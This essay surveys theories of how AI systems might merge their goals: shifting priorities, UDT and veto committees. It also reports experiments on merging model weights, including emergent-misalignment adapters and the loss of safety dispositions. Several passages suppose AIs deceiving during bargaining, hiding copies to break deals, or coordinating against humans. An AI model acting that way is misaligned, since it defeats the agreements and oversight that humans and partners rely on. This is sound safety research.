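Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests that the process could also resemble moral discovery. The hidden coin links a claim about how the world works to a claim about which utility function is correct, so evidence for the first counts as evidence for the second. Many people feel that moral questions have objective answers they can find by observing the world, and Critch speculates that someone implicitly following such a rule might have that feeling.

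### Keeping the bargain

The theorem applies only if each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Critch considers this unrealistic when Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She would treat his opinion as evidence, and might give up some of her starting priority in exchange for his information. AIs that can easily copy data to one another might settle much of their disagreement this way before merging, which would bring them closer to the fixed view. They could still disagree about how to interpret the same data.

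The parties also have to report their beliefs honestly. One referee in the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought that the rule ensures this because it rewards whoever supplies the more accurate model. Critch lists honesty as an unsolved problem, and the cake example supports his caution. Suppose Alice really gives red a 60 per cent chance and Bob gives it 10 per cent, with equal starting priorities. If Alice is honest, she gets the whole cake if it is red, but a green cake lowers her priority to 0.31, just under one-third, and she gets nothing. She therefore expects 18. If she pretends to think the colours equally likely, she still gets the whole cake if it is red, but a green one leaves her priority at 0.36 and the robot halves it. She now expects 26. The lie protects her if her prediction is wrong, but it lowers Bob's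 own expectation from 27 to 18.

The agent needs a full memory, since a robot that forgot the cake's colour could not settle the bet, but storing the running odds would be enough to track its priorities. A combined system that replaced itself with a successor would have to pass those odds on, or the loser would regain its original priority. Critch also notes that the mathematics assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, which is a poor description of an AI that others can copy or simulate.

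The hardest condition to meet may be that losers honour the deal. Desai and colleagues simulated the reward the losing party would expect from the rest of each run. The party that wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned away from it, and then its expected reward fell sharply. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. This matters less if the contributors have given the successor all their resources and shut themselves down, because nobody is left to withdraw, but companies and states will usually still be around to do so.

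Critch and Russell hoped to avert AI races between states by making joint ownership more attractive. If two nations cannot agree on what a shared AI should do, each may build its own, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A deal that each side values at 27 is easier to sign than one it values at 20. But it may be harder to keep, because the side that loses the bets ends up with little say over a very powerful system and may still have an army. One referee doubted that people would sign, since they often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side.

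### Averaging the beliefs instead

The contributors could try to avoid this by pooling their beliefs into one forecast and their utility functions into one goal, then building an ordinary agent with both. Economists have shown that this conflicts with Pareto optimality. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group accepts any belief its members all share and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. The group can meet these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result. With a weak Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules are possible,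 and with a strong one, no rule is possible.

In the cake example, averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs makes red and green equally likely. Neither of their utility functions mentions colour, so the robot ignores it and passes up a bet that both of them want. Critch and Russell's agent escapes the impossibility results because it doesn't keep beliefs and values separate, since the hidden coin determines both.

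Some economists would rather weaken the Pareto condition. Mongin (2017) calls a unanimous preference "spurious" when the members have conflicting reasons for it, even if each member's reasons are sound. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Both want to fight because each is 85 per cent sure of winning, but they can't both be right. Someone responsible for the welfare of both might reasonably overrule them.

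Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto condition in this spirit, and find that the group should then average its members' utilities and average their beliefs. Dietrich objects that such a group is inconsistent over time. In one version of the duel, the group values fighting at −0.75 and not fighting at 0. It then learns that the second man does not have the better weapon he might have had. By Bayes' rule, this should raise the value of fighting to about 0.08, but averaging the two men's revised beliefs gives −0.19. The group had planned to fight if it received this news, but it backs out when the news arrives. Dietrich proposes taking roots of the members' probabilities and multiplying them, instead of adding the probabilities. The group's beliefs then obey Bayes' rule and its priorities stay fixed.

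Other work also favours limiting these bets. Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, applies the Pareto condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as evidence accumulates, and shows that a planner who respects this restricted condition must be a utilitarian. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, describe circumstances in which restricting financial trading is desirable when people's beliefs differ.

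These proposals could restore a fixed compromise, but they suit a planner responsible for both parties, and two AIs negotiating for themselves have no planner. Dietrich's method would combine Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the cake into 50–50, so the robot would halve the cake and each would expect 20. Either could then propose the bet, and the other would accept. They would decline only if their goals gave them a reason to care that their agreement was spurious, and a goal of making paperclips gives them no such reason.

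### Updateless agents

Dai has suggested another defense of the fixed view. If AIs can merge, they will probably use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two AIs with such a procedure would merge into a third that also has it. Theorists already look for procedures that are closed under self-modification, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would have no reason to replace them. Dai's candidate is updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent uses its original beliefs to choose a policy for every situation it might meet, then follows it without revising those beliefs. Dai suspected that Critch's argument doesn't apply to such agents, but had not spent much time on the question.

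In the cake example, the reply changes the description more than the outcome. A UDT robot with equal priorities would compare complete policies and adopt the bet, which scores 27 against 20 for halving. If it then saw a red cake, it would give everything to Alice, as its policy requires, and its priorities would still be equal. Bob goes hungry whether or not we say the robot's priorities shifted. They look fixed if we consider whole policies and shifting if we consider single decisions.

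The reply could make more difference to whether Bob keeps the deal. In the comments on the forum essay *Geometric UDT*, its author writes that probabilities in UDT feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much an agent cares about each way the world might go. On this reading, Bob cares mainly about worlds with green cakes and has traded away his claim to the red ones. If he is updateless too, seeing a red cake gives him no reason to regret the trade or try to undo it.

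*Geometric UDT* works out part of the theory by treating the different utility functions a single agent might have as parties to a Nash bargain. The resulting policy is Pareto optimal, so it also maximises expected utility under some set of starting beliefs, and the outcome of the bargain is again a UDT agent. The method fails if two of the utility functions are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of everyone's gains can never rise above zero, and the agent becomes indifferent to improvements that would help all the others.

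UDT agents may also fail to learn. The same essay describes an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows, worth 100, or puppies, worth 90, and that will soon find out which. Suppose that each set of values also applies, with equal weight, to what happens in the world where the other set is the true one. Making rainbows regardless then has an expected value of 100, while making whatever humans turn out to want has an expected value of 95, so the AI would make rainbows even after discovering that humans want puppies. One commenter replied that, on those assumptions, making rainbows is the right choice. A related essay, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that agents need to start with a broad range of hypotheses to learn, but that a UDT agent that does so probably won't learn, because some of the stranger hypotheses will distort its choices.

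Dai's suggestion also sets aside logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts an agent could work out from what it already knows but hasn't. For instance, two AIs might disagree about whether a very large number is prime and stake some of their priority on the answer. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't cover that bet either.

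## The view that AIs have no clean goals to merge

The theorems behind the fixed and shifting views assume that each contributor has a utility function. Present language models have no separate utility function that a developer could copy out. A model's tendency to flatter its users comes from the same billions of network weights as its knowledge of French and chemistry. Commenters on Dai's 2019 post raised this problem and questioned whether AIs would coordinate as easily as Dai expected.

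### Values without a formula

One commenter argued that even an AI that behaves like a utility maximiser may encode its utility function in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Two AIs can't merge their goals by averaging their utility functions if neither can state its own.

Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to state their goals, only to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI each contain a sub-network that takes a description of an outcome and returns a score. A successor could run both sub-networks on every plan, multiply the scores by the agreed priorities and choose the plan with the highest total, even if nobody could interpret either sub-network. Dai conceded that setting the priorities would probably require looking inside the sub-networks. Their scores, like any utilities, have no natural common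 scale.

There may be no such sub-network to isolate, because an AI's values may be inseparable from the way it reasons. Dai replied that if AIs with separable values can be nearly as intelligent as the rest, they will merge, coordinate better and outcompete those that can't merge. Dai added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise. Dai also expects self-improving AIs to end up with an explicit representation of their values, since this would protect them from drift and manipulation.

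The second answer allows merging but gives up much of the fixed view. Suppose one AI never lies, and another lies whenever it would help a user. Their successor could compromise by lying half as often as the second AI, by telling only small lies, or by refusing to answer when the truth would hurt. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which compromise to pick, because it applies only when there are utility functions to add together. A human who knew only that the AIs had "compromised on honesty" would know very little about the successor.

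The competition argument depends on how much intelligence an AI gives up by keeping its values separate from the rest of its thinking, and nobody has measured that. The argument is also about the long run, so the first AIs powerful enough to make deals to merge could still lack separate values.

### Reasons to doubt easy coordination

The same commenter pointed out that bodies make humans easier to punish. Humans have trouble hiding from a government, but a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break a promise and disappear. In Dai's scheme, the contributors hand their resources to the successor and shut down. A paperclip AI that had hidden a copy of itself beforehand would get its share of the compromise, and the copy would still be free to work against the compromise.

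An example from the discussion shows how a broken promise can hurt the party that relied on it. Country A would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a die instead, with A taking over B on nine of its ten faces. But if nothing binds A to the result, A can lose the roll and invade anyway. B's chance of being taken over then rises to 99 per cent, so B should refuse to roll.

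Other commenters thought software had advantages that might make up for this. An AI can show another AI its source code and exact memory, and the other can simulate it. But an AI could choose which code to show, so inspection helps only if the inspector can confirm that the AI is running the code it shows and that no other copy exists.

AIs with very different designs may also find each other hard to predict. Human negotiators can guess a lot about each other because they share a biology, but AIs could differ much more in their goals and ways of thinking. If two AIs cannot predict each other, they will also struggle to verify a successor, because each has to judge whether a design the other proposes will do what the other says.

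The economist Robin Hanson doubts that matching values would improve coordination as much as Dai supposes, because people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. If two AIs both want as many paperclips as possible, and each must choose one of two mines at random without communicating, they will end up at the same mine half the time. Dai thinks that differences in values cause most real coordination costs. A merger would remove the agency costs of a large company, but a successor spread over many data centres would still have to move information between them.

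In a later exchange in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful but questioned why they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Daniel Kokotajlo had compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans, and Hanson objected that horses did not build humans or assign each one to serve a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered that building the AIs helps people only if they use the opportunity to align or limit them. Hanson's point is a reason not to assume that AIs will side with each other by default, but it is weaker against a deal between two AIs that have each worked out that they would gain.

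Another commenter, in a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, expected AI to make cooperation easier without a radical break from past trends, because most technologies have not disrupted centuries-long trends in how people resolve conflicts. The commenter considered explicit utility functions the weakest assumption in Dai's argument. Dai argued more generally that designers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favour them. The commenter replied that evolution also favours organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai meant only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, so the dispute is again about enforcement. Neither side gave a date or a rate, so a slow start to AI cooperation would be compatible with both positions.

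### Selection for simple values

According to another reply in these discussions, AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, have an advantage both in acquiring an explicit utility function and in negotiating a joint successor, which is bad news for AI risk.

Simple goals are plausibly easier to check. The parties to a merger have to describe each contributor's values, agree on them, and confirm that the successor has them. "Make paperclips" fits on one line. It would take far longer to describe a goal like most people's, which includes friendship, fairness, the survival of forests and a dislike of being bored, and every added clause could introduce a mistake or a trick. An AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist also doesn't mind who makes them, while one that wants to make them itself loses something by shutting down.

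Selection could act on values in two ways. It could favour AIs with simple goals, if they merge early and the resulting bloc outcompetes the rest. It could also remove some of the values of an AI that does join. Suppose an AI cares about nine things but can describe only three of them well enough for its partner to check. If it merges on those terms, the successor inherits only those three. The other six are lost even though no rival outcompeted the AI, which may have judged that losing them was better than being left out. An AI that shared complicated human values would be especially vulnerable to this kind of loss.

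But simple goals can make it harder to reach a deal. Two AIs that each value one product linearly want the same resources, so apart from avoiding a fight they may have little to offer each other. AIs that care about many things can trade. If one cares mostly about what happens on land and a little about the sea, and the other has the opposite priorities, each can give up what it values less. Simple linear goals were also the ones for which a tiny change in priorities moved everything from paperclips to staples. Simplicity therefore makes a merger easier to verify but can make it harder to agree on, and how strongly selection favours simple goals depends on which of these is the bottleneck. It also depends on whether many AIs with different values compete before anyone else decides which ones survive. Today, human developers decide that, and they mostly choose useful models.

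### A committee with vetoes

Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, makes a related objection to merging by weighted average. He argues that it rewards deception during bargaining, including self-deception, and that nothing in the merged agent separately protects each party's interests afterwards. The parties could keep that protection by forming a committee in which each has a veto and changes go ahead only if all of them gain.

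Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI jointly own three mining sites but can run only one at a time. Each AI's goal is to maximize the amount of its own product.

| Site | Paperclips (tonnes a day) | Staples (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 |
| South | 3 | 2 |
| East | 1 | 3 |

They start with no site running, and the chances to open or switch to each site come up one at a time. If East comes up first, they both accept it, since they prefer any site to none. The staple AI then vetoes North and South, so the committee stays at East. If North comes up first, they accept it too, but the paperclip AI vetoes a switch to East, and they move to South when it comes up. If South comes up first, they stay there. Once all three sites have come up, the committee is at East in two of the six possible orders and at South in the other four, even though its members, their goals and its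 rules are the same in every case.

No utility function describes this committee. It won't switch between East and North in either direction, or between East and South. These refusals can't mean that it values the sites in each pair equally, because North and South would then be worth the same, and both members prefer South to North. Economists call such preferences incomplete because, for some pairs of options, the committee neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

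The committee never makes a switch that either member regrets, so nobody can lead it through a circle of switches and charge it for each one. John Wentworth used this kind of reasoning to argue that some systems, such as financial markets, can avoid exploitation without being utility maximisers. His conclusion challenges the usual argument that advanced AIs will have utility functions because they would otherwise be exploitable.

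Wentworth later changed position. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that avoiding being drained of money is a weaker achievement than never passing up free money. The committee does sometimes pass up free money. Suppose only two of the three sites come up, one after the other, with all six ordered pairs equally likely. If North comes up and then East, the committee is left at North, which both members like less than South. Over the six cases, each AI averages 2.17 tonnes a day.

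*Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth explains the reversal, proposes a contract. In this example, the paperclip AI would promise in advance not to veto a switch from North to East, and the staple AI would promise not to veto one from East to South. The committee would then end up at East as often as before, but its one-in-six chance of staying at North would become an extra one-in-six chance of ending up at South. Both averages would rise to 2.33 tonnes. If the chance to switch from East to South came up twice as often as the chance to switch from North to East, the staple AI would gain nothing from this deal, so the contract would require it to give up its veto only if a coin landed heads.

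After signing, the committee prefers South to East and East to North. Bargaining has returned the members to the fixed view, because a single maximiser with equal priorities would rank the sites the same way, by their total outputs of 5, 4 and 3 tonnes.

*Why Not Subagents?* lists some conditions for this. The members have to think ahead when they sign, although in the simple model they consider only the next switch when they vote. They also need similar beliefs about which opportunities will arise. Otherwise they may find no contract that both want, though they could bet on their differing beliefs, which leads towards the shifting view. Finally, the promises have to be binding, because a staple AI already at East would want its veto back if South came up. Committees should therefore last unless the AIs can bind themselves, in which case they should turn into single maximisers, so the critics'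 doubts about enforcement are also relevant to what kind of agent a merger produces.

Merging could affect human control of AIs with incomplete preferences. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliot Thornley has proposed using such preferences to make AIs easier to shut down. An AI with no preference between running for a short time and a long time would have no reason to resist the off switch. Whether such an AI would complete its preferences by itself is disputed, because a single agent may not contain separate parties that would gain from a contract to do so. A merger does involve separate parties. A partner would probably care whether the joint successor could be switched off, and an AI with no preference about this would have little reason to object to the partner's choice.

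Unlike the other two views, the veto committee never requires a member to accept less than it already has. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a contributor whose predictions fail can lose nearly everything. *Coalitional agency* describes something similar to the committee inside a single agent, whose goals bargain with one another and change over time in ways that depend heavily on where they started. Even a "dumb" part of such an agent might keep its influence as other parts become highly intelligent, because it secured that influence early. For an outside observer, the history then matters as much as the goals. Someone who controlled which site came up first could decide between South and East without changing either AI's values.

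### Combining tendencies directly

Agents can also be combined without first separating their goals from their behaviour. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to different outcomes, and take the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility for that outcome. This suits language models, which already produce probabilities.

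Suppose two agents both give staples a probability of 90 per cent. One gives paperclips 8 per cent and thumbtacks 2 per cent, and the other reverses those two figures. Averaging their probabilities gives 90, 5 and 5. Multiplying them, taking square roots and rescaling to a total of 100 gives about 92, 4 and 4, which puts more weight on staples, the outcome they agree on. If an agent's utility for each outcome is the natural log of the probability it gives that outcome, each agent's expected utility is −0.375 under its own probabilities, falls to −0.417 under the average and rises to −0.360 under the multiplied version.

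Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never leave every member strictly better off, and that no method can when there are only two possible outcomes. Multiplying can, but only if the members agree enough. If two agents both gave staples 70 per cent, and one split the rest 20–10 while the other split it 10–20, multiplying would leave each slightly worse off than alone. The approach also assumes that an agent wants whatever it tends to do, which would count a model's bad habits among its values.

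### What each view predicts about real models

Experiments on present models can test whether the models have coherent goals to bargain over, and whether combining the models preserves those goals. They can't test whether AIs would make these bargains, because engineers choose the models and the mixing coefficients.

| Test | Fixed compromise | Shifting compromise | No clean goals |
|---|---|---|---|
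| Estimate priorities from some tasks and use them to predict behaviour on others | Works | Works until relevant new evidence arrives | Often fails |
| Present the same evidence or training in a different order | Same priorities | Same final priorities | Can produce a different system |
| Combine the same contributors by another method, on the same terms | Same goal | Same rule | Different dispositions survive |

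A compromise between linear utilities jumps suddenly as the mixing coefficient changes, so a sudden jump in behaviour would not refute the fixed view. It would be stronger evidence against that view if one disposition switched at a coefficient of 0.3 and another at 0.8, and no single set of priorities accounted for both. A disposition that neither contributor had would also be hard to explain on the fixed view.

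The order of events helps to distinguish the shifting view from the committee. Critch and Russell's rule updates priorities by multiplication, so the order doesn't affect the result. If Alice wins three of the 60–40 bets and Bob wins two, her priority is 0.6 whether her wins came first or last. A committee with vetoes can reach a different result when the same events happen in a different order.

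If present models failed these tests, that would be evidence against the fixed view as a description of them. But Dai predicts that competition and self-improvement will make later models more separable. Comparing models of increasing capability would test that prediction more directly. If Dai is right, priorities estimated from one set of tasks should predict behaviour on other tasks more accurately as models improve.

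## What averaging network weights does to the contributors' dispositions

In experiments on present models, averaging weights comes close to blending a disposition proportionally when the contributors already share it, but when only one of them has it, the merged model may keep nearly all of it or almost none. If merging were always proportional, an equal merge would put every disposition at the midpoint between the contributors, so merging a model that refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests with one that refuses 10 per cent would produce a model that refuses 50 per cent. Anyone who had tested the contributors could then predict the merged model's behaviour, and the mixing coefficients would work rather like priorities.

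### Two-number models

A simple merge takes a weighted sum of the changes that fine-tuning made to each contributor and adds it to their shared base, so opposite changes can cancel. For example, a toy model might have only two network weights, both 1.0 in the base. Fine-tuning turns them into (1.6, 1.1) in contributor A and (0.5, 0.8) in contributor B, so the changes are (+0.6, +0.1) and (−0.5, −0.2). An equal mix adds half of each change to the base and gives (1.05, 0.95). The changes mostly cancel, which leaves the merged model much closer to the base than either contributor was.

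Yadav, Tam and Choshen, in *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, liken averaging to a vote in which models may disagree or abstain. Their method, TIES, is meant to prevent opposing changes from cancelling. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the steps. TIES first resets each contributor's smallest changes to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes at each position to choose a sign, and averages only the changes that have that sign. In the toy case, if TIES drops each model's smaller change, A keeps (+0.6, 0) and B keeps (−0.5, 0). The sum at the first position is +0.1, so the chosen sign is positive and only A's +0.6 counts. The merged model is (1.6, 1.0), and B's change has no effect on it despite being almost as large as A's.

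DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Dropping half would turn A's +0.6 into either 0 or +1.2. That is a large error for a single number, but the errors tend to cancel over billions of numbers. DARE-TIES applies this random deletion before the TIES vote.

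All these methods normally need a common base, partly because separately trained networks arrange their units differently. Song and Zheng give a related reason based on loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Models fine-tuned from one base tend to lie in the same valley of low loss, so loss stays low along a straight line between them. Separately trained models tend to lie in different valleys, and their average can land on the ridge between, where loss is higher. But low loss shows only that the merged model still does its tasks well. Two models in the same valley can be equally fluent and have quite different dispositions, and low loss doesn't determine which of these their average will have.

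### Merging misaligned adapters

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested dispositions directly. It used publicly released adapters that show emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and both also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to medicine or money. Each adapter came in two versions, for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, open models with roughly 14 billion and 8 billion weights.

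To measure the broad misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight general questions, such as what it would wish for or how it would rule the world. To measure the narrow behaviour, they asked versions of the same questions set in medicine or finance. The medical versions came with the released adapters, and the researchers wrote the financial ones. A language model judged the answers, and the score was the percentage of coherent answers it rated as misaligned. The base models scored zero on both sets. A human checked 62 answers and agreed with the judge on 90 per cent of them.

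Zhou and Rodolà then merged each adapter with a partner. They rescaled the partner's changes to the same size as the adapter's, so that a 40% share would mean much the same for every partner. The table shows how much broad misalignment survived. Where both contributors were misaligned, 100% would mean the merged model had exactly the misalignment expected from a proportional blend of the two. Where the partner was benign, meaning it had been trained on an unrelated harmless task, the figures are percentages of the original adapter's misalignment, and the last column gives the percentage a proportional blend would keep.

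| Partner's share | Both misaligned, Qwen | Both misaligned, Llama | Benign partner, Qwen | Benign partner, Llama | Benign partner, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 92% | 78% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 86% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 88% | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 83% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% | 1% | 1% or less | 50% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

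Merging two misaligned contributors therefore produces a model nearly as misaligned as a proportional blend would be, at any mix in the range, even though the two learned from different material. Earlier research that Zhou and Rodolà cite found that misaligned models converge on much the same internal direction. If so, the two adapters' changes would largely reinforce each other along that direction, instead of cancelling as in the toy case.

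Averaging a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B equally with a benign partner leaves 1 per cent of the misalignment, whereas a proportional effect would leave 50 per cent. Most of the loss happens as the benign partner's share rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Linear utilities can also produce sudden drops, so comparing different dispositions of the same model is more informative than the drop itself.

### Why the broad misbehaviour fades first

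When the benign adapter made up 0.4 of the merge, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10 per cent of its broad misalignment but 37 per cent of its tendency to give harmful medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, covering four adapters at seven mixes. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad behaviour in none. The other six were mostly at the ends of the range, where the merge had either barely affected the two behaviours or removed both. The narrow behaviour also survived better when the Llama adapters' original benign partner was replaced with one trained on mathematics or information retrieval. But the size of the gap varied. When the partner was random noise with a share of a quarter, the Qwen financial adapter kept 87 per cent of its broad misalignment and 88 per cent of the narrow behaviour.

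Averaging alone doesn't explain why the broad and narrow behaviours fade differently. Giving the partner a 0.4 share of the average shrinks all of the adapter's changes to 60 per cent of their original size, whichever behaviour they support. If behaviour were proportional to the changes, the broad and narrow behaviours would fade at the same rate.

Another two-number model shows how merging can weaken a broad habit more than a narrow one. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and harmful training moves it to (1, 1). The strength of the narrow habit is the average of the two numbers, and the strength of the broad habit is their product. Merging the trained model with a partner still at (0, 0), whose share is 0.4, gives (0.6, 0.6). The narrow habit falls to 0.6 and the broad one to 0.36. If one number is instead set to 0 and the other stays at 1, the narrow habit falls to 0.5 and the broad one disappears.

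Zhou and Rodolà ran much the same deletion test on the real adapters, without a partner. They kept random subsets of each adapter's changes, and the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons. With 60 per cent of the changes left, the narrow behaviour kept about 30 per cent of its original strength on Qwen and 20 per cent on Llama, while the broad misalignment never exceeded about 10 per cent. The narrow behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly in the network. One guess is that training built several routes to it by rewarding it directly, whereas the broad misalignment was a side effect.

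Small changes that merging might wash out do not explain the result. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of an adapter's changes preserved 74 per cent of the broad misalignment and 86 per cent of the narrow behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

The gap can make a merged model look safer than it is. A developer who suspects that an adapter is misaligned might mix in 40 per cent of a harmless one, then test the result with general questions about wishes and ruling the world. On those questions, nine-tenths of the misalignment would be gone, so the merge would appear to have worked. But the model would still give harmful medical answers more than a third as often as before.

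The rescaling in the experiment matters. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the mathematics adapter at its natural size, the broad misalignment again faded first. With the retrieval adapter, which strongly aligned the model, a share of only 10 per cent removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. Merging with a suitable adapter can therefore remove the narrow harm too, but a developer has to test for that harm to know whether it is gone.

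The no-clean-goals view roughly predicts this result, in which different dispositions of one model respond differently to the same mix. The result doesn't settle the matter, because a system with a single coherent goal could also have reasons to behave differently in hospitals than elsewhere. A better test keeps the contributors and the mix fixed and changes the merging method. With a benign share of 0.1 on Qwen, simple averaging kept 85 per cent of the broad misalignment and TIES kept 48 per cent. At 0.25, DARE kept 50 per cent, simple averaging 36 per cent and TIES 19 per cent.

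TIES weakens the narrow behaviour as well as the broad misalignment, so much of its difference from simple averaging comes from giving the partner more influence than the stated share suggests. Half of the narrow behaviour remains when the partner's share is 0.3 under simple averaging or 0.2 under TIES. At those shares, 34 per cent of the broad misalignment remains under simple averaging and 26 per cent under TIES. The choice of method therefore has a large effect on how much of a contributor's behaviour survives and a much smaller effect on which behaviours survive.

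### An ability that merging could not assemble

One might also expect merging to build a disposition out of parts. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, adapters that read the numbers inside another network as it works and answer questions about them. One parent had learned to classify what those numbers represent, and the other to answer questions about the instructions a model had received. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The researchers then gave all three a task none had trained for, which was to discover a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

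The jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7 per cent of the time, and neither parent found it more than 9.5 per cent of the time. The researchers merged the parents in various proportions and by several methods, including TIES, and the merged models found the word between 6.2 and 12.6 per cent of the time. The best merge was 53 per cent as successful as the joint oracle at finding secret words, but 84 per cent as good at classification after correcting for lucky guesses.

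The joint oracle had the same two kinds of lesson as its parents, but how close an average of the parents comes to it depends on how joint training changes the network's weights. Suppose the models have three weights, one parent's changes are (1, 0, 0) and the other's are (0, 1, 0), but joint training produces changes of (1, 1, 1). A weighted sum of the parents' changes can match the first two numbers exactly, but it leaves the third at 0 because neither parent changed that weight.

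The real networks showed the same problem on a large scale. The best weighted sum of the parents reproduced 37 per cent of the joint oracle's changes on Qwen3-8B, measured by squared size, and 30 per cent on Gemma-2-9B. Giving each part of the network its own mixing coefficients raised these figures only to 40 and 33 per cent. With the leftover changes alone, the network found no secret words. But when Zhou and Rodolà gradually added them back to the best weighted sum on Qwen, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7 to 23.7 per cent. The averaging rule gives no way to predict that the missing part would matter so much for this ability and so little for classification.

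For AIs that want to combine, this suggests that merging their networks can produce a different system from training one network on both sets of lessons, even if the contributors and the terms are the same. However, finding a secret word is an ability, and we don't yet know whether values would behave the same way. Merging may also produce something new in other cases, even though it failed to assemble this ability. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model when merged.

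All of Zhou and Rodolà's merges combined adapters on models with 8 to 14 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The experiments use misalignment as a stand-in for values. A tendency to give bad advice is easy to measure, but it may be much less robust than a goal that a capable AI understands and tries to protect. They also test only single merges of finished models, whereas developers sometimes average weights repeatedly during training or use a merged model as the starting point for distillation.

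### Equal shares, unequal influence

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned and merged all of a model's weights instead of adapters, though the model, Gemma-3-1B, was tiny, with about a billion weights. They trained one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale and another to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them. A good assistant should have both of these safety dispositions. The researchers merged the copies in equal shares by four methods, without rescaling either one.

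| | Correct harm grades | Disguised attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Proportional blend | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Four actual merges | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% |

After merging, refusal survived almost intact, but grading accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and the refusing model's weight changes were four to five times larger in every layer. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in direction, so they were not simply cancelling. Instead, the larger changes overwhelmed the smaller ones. Where their signs differed, TIES chose the refusing model's sign 73.5 per cent of the time.

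The size of a contributor's changes works much like the units of a utility function. A model that training has moved further from the base has more influence over a simple average, much as the staple AI gained influence over a simple sum by using smaller units. Equal mixing coefficients therefore don't guarantee equal treatment, just as equal priorities don't. Rescaling the changes, as Zhou and Rodolà did, is like putting utilities on a common scale.

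The size of the weight changes only partly explained why refusal survived better. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced its largest changes. Simple averaging still gave correct grades only 10.5 per cent of the time, while refusals fell to 58.8 per cent. DARE-TIES roughly doubled correct grades, to 20.0 per cent, and halved refusals, to 29.2 per cent. Switching methods strengthened grading and weakened refusal with the same contributors in the same shares, although refusal remained more common. This is clearer evidence than the misaligned-adapter results that the compromise depends on the merging method, but it comes from one very small model and one pair of skills.

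### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

An older result seems to conflict with the finding that merging with a benign model removes misalignment. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general assistants with specialist models in science and medicine, and concluded that merging spreads misalignment. They measured safety as the percentage of safe responses to 1,733 dangerous prompts.

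On safety, the assistant Mistral scored 91.5 and the science specialist MAmmoTH scored 64.8. The TIES merge of the two with the highest scientific accuracy scored 72.7, closer to the specialist. But a TIES merge of Llama 3, which scored 97.9, and the biology specialist OpenBioLLM, which scored 48.3, scored 89.3, much closer to the safer model. The worst results came when software chose the mixing coefficients to maximise skill alone. One such merge combined models that scored 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0, and it scored 49.1, lower than any of them.

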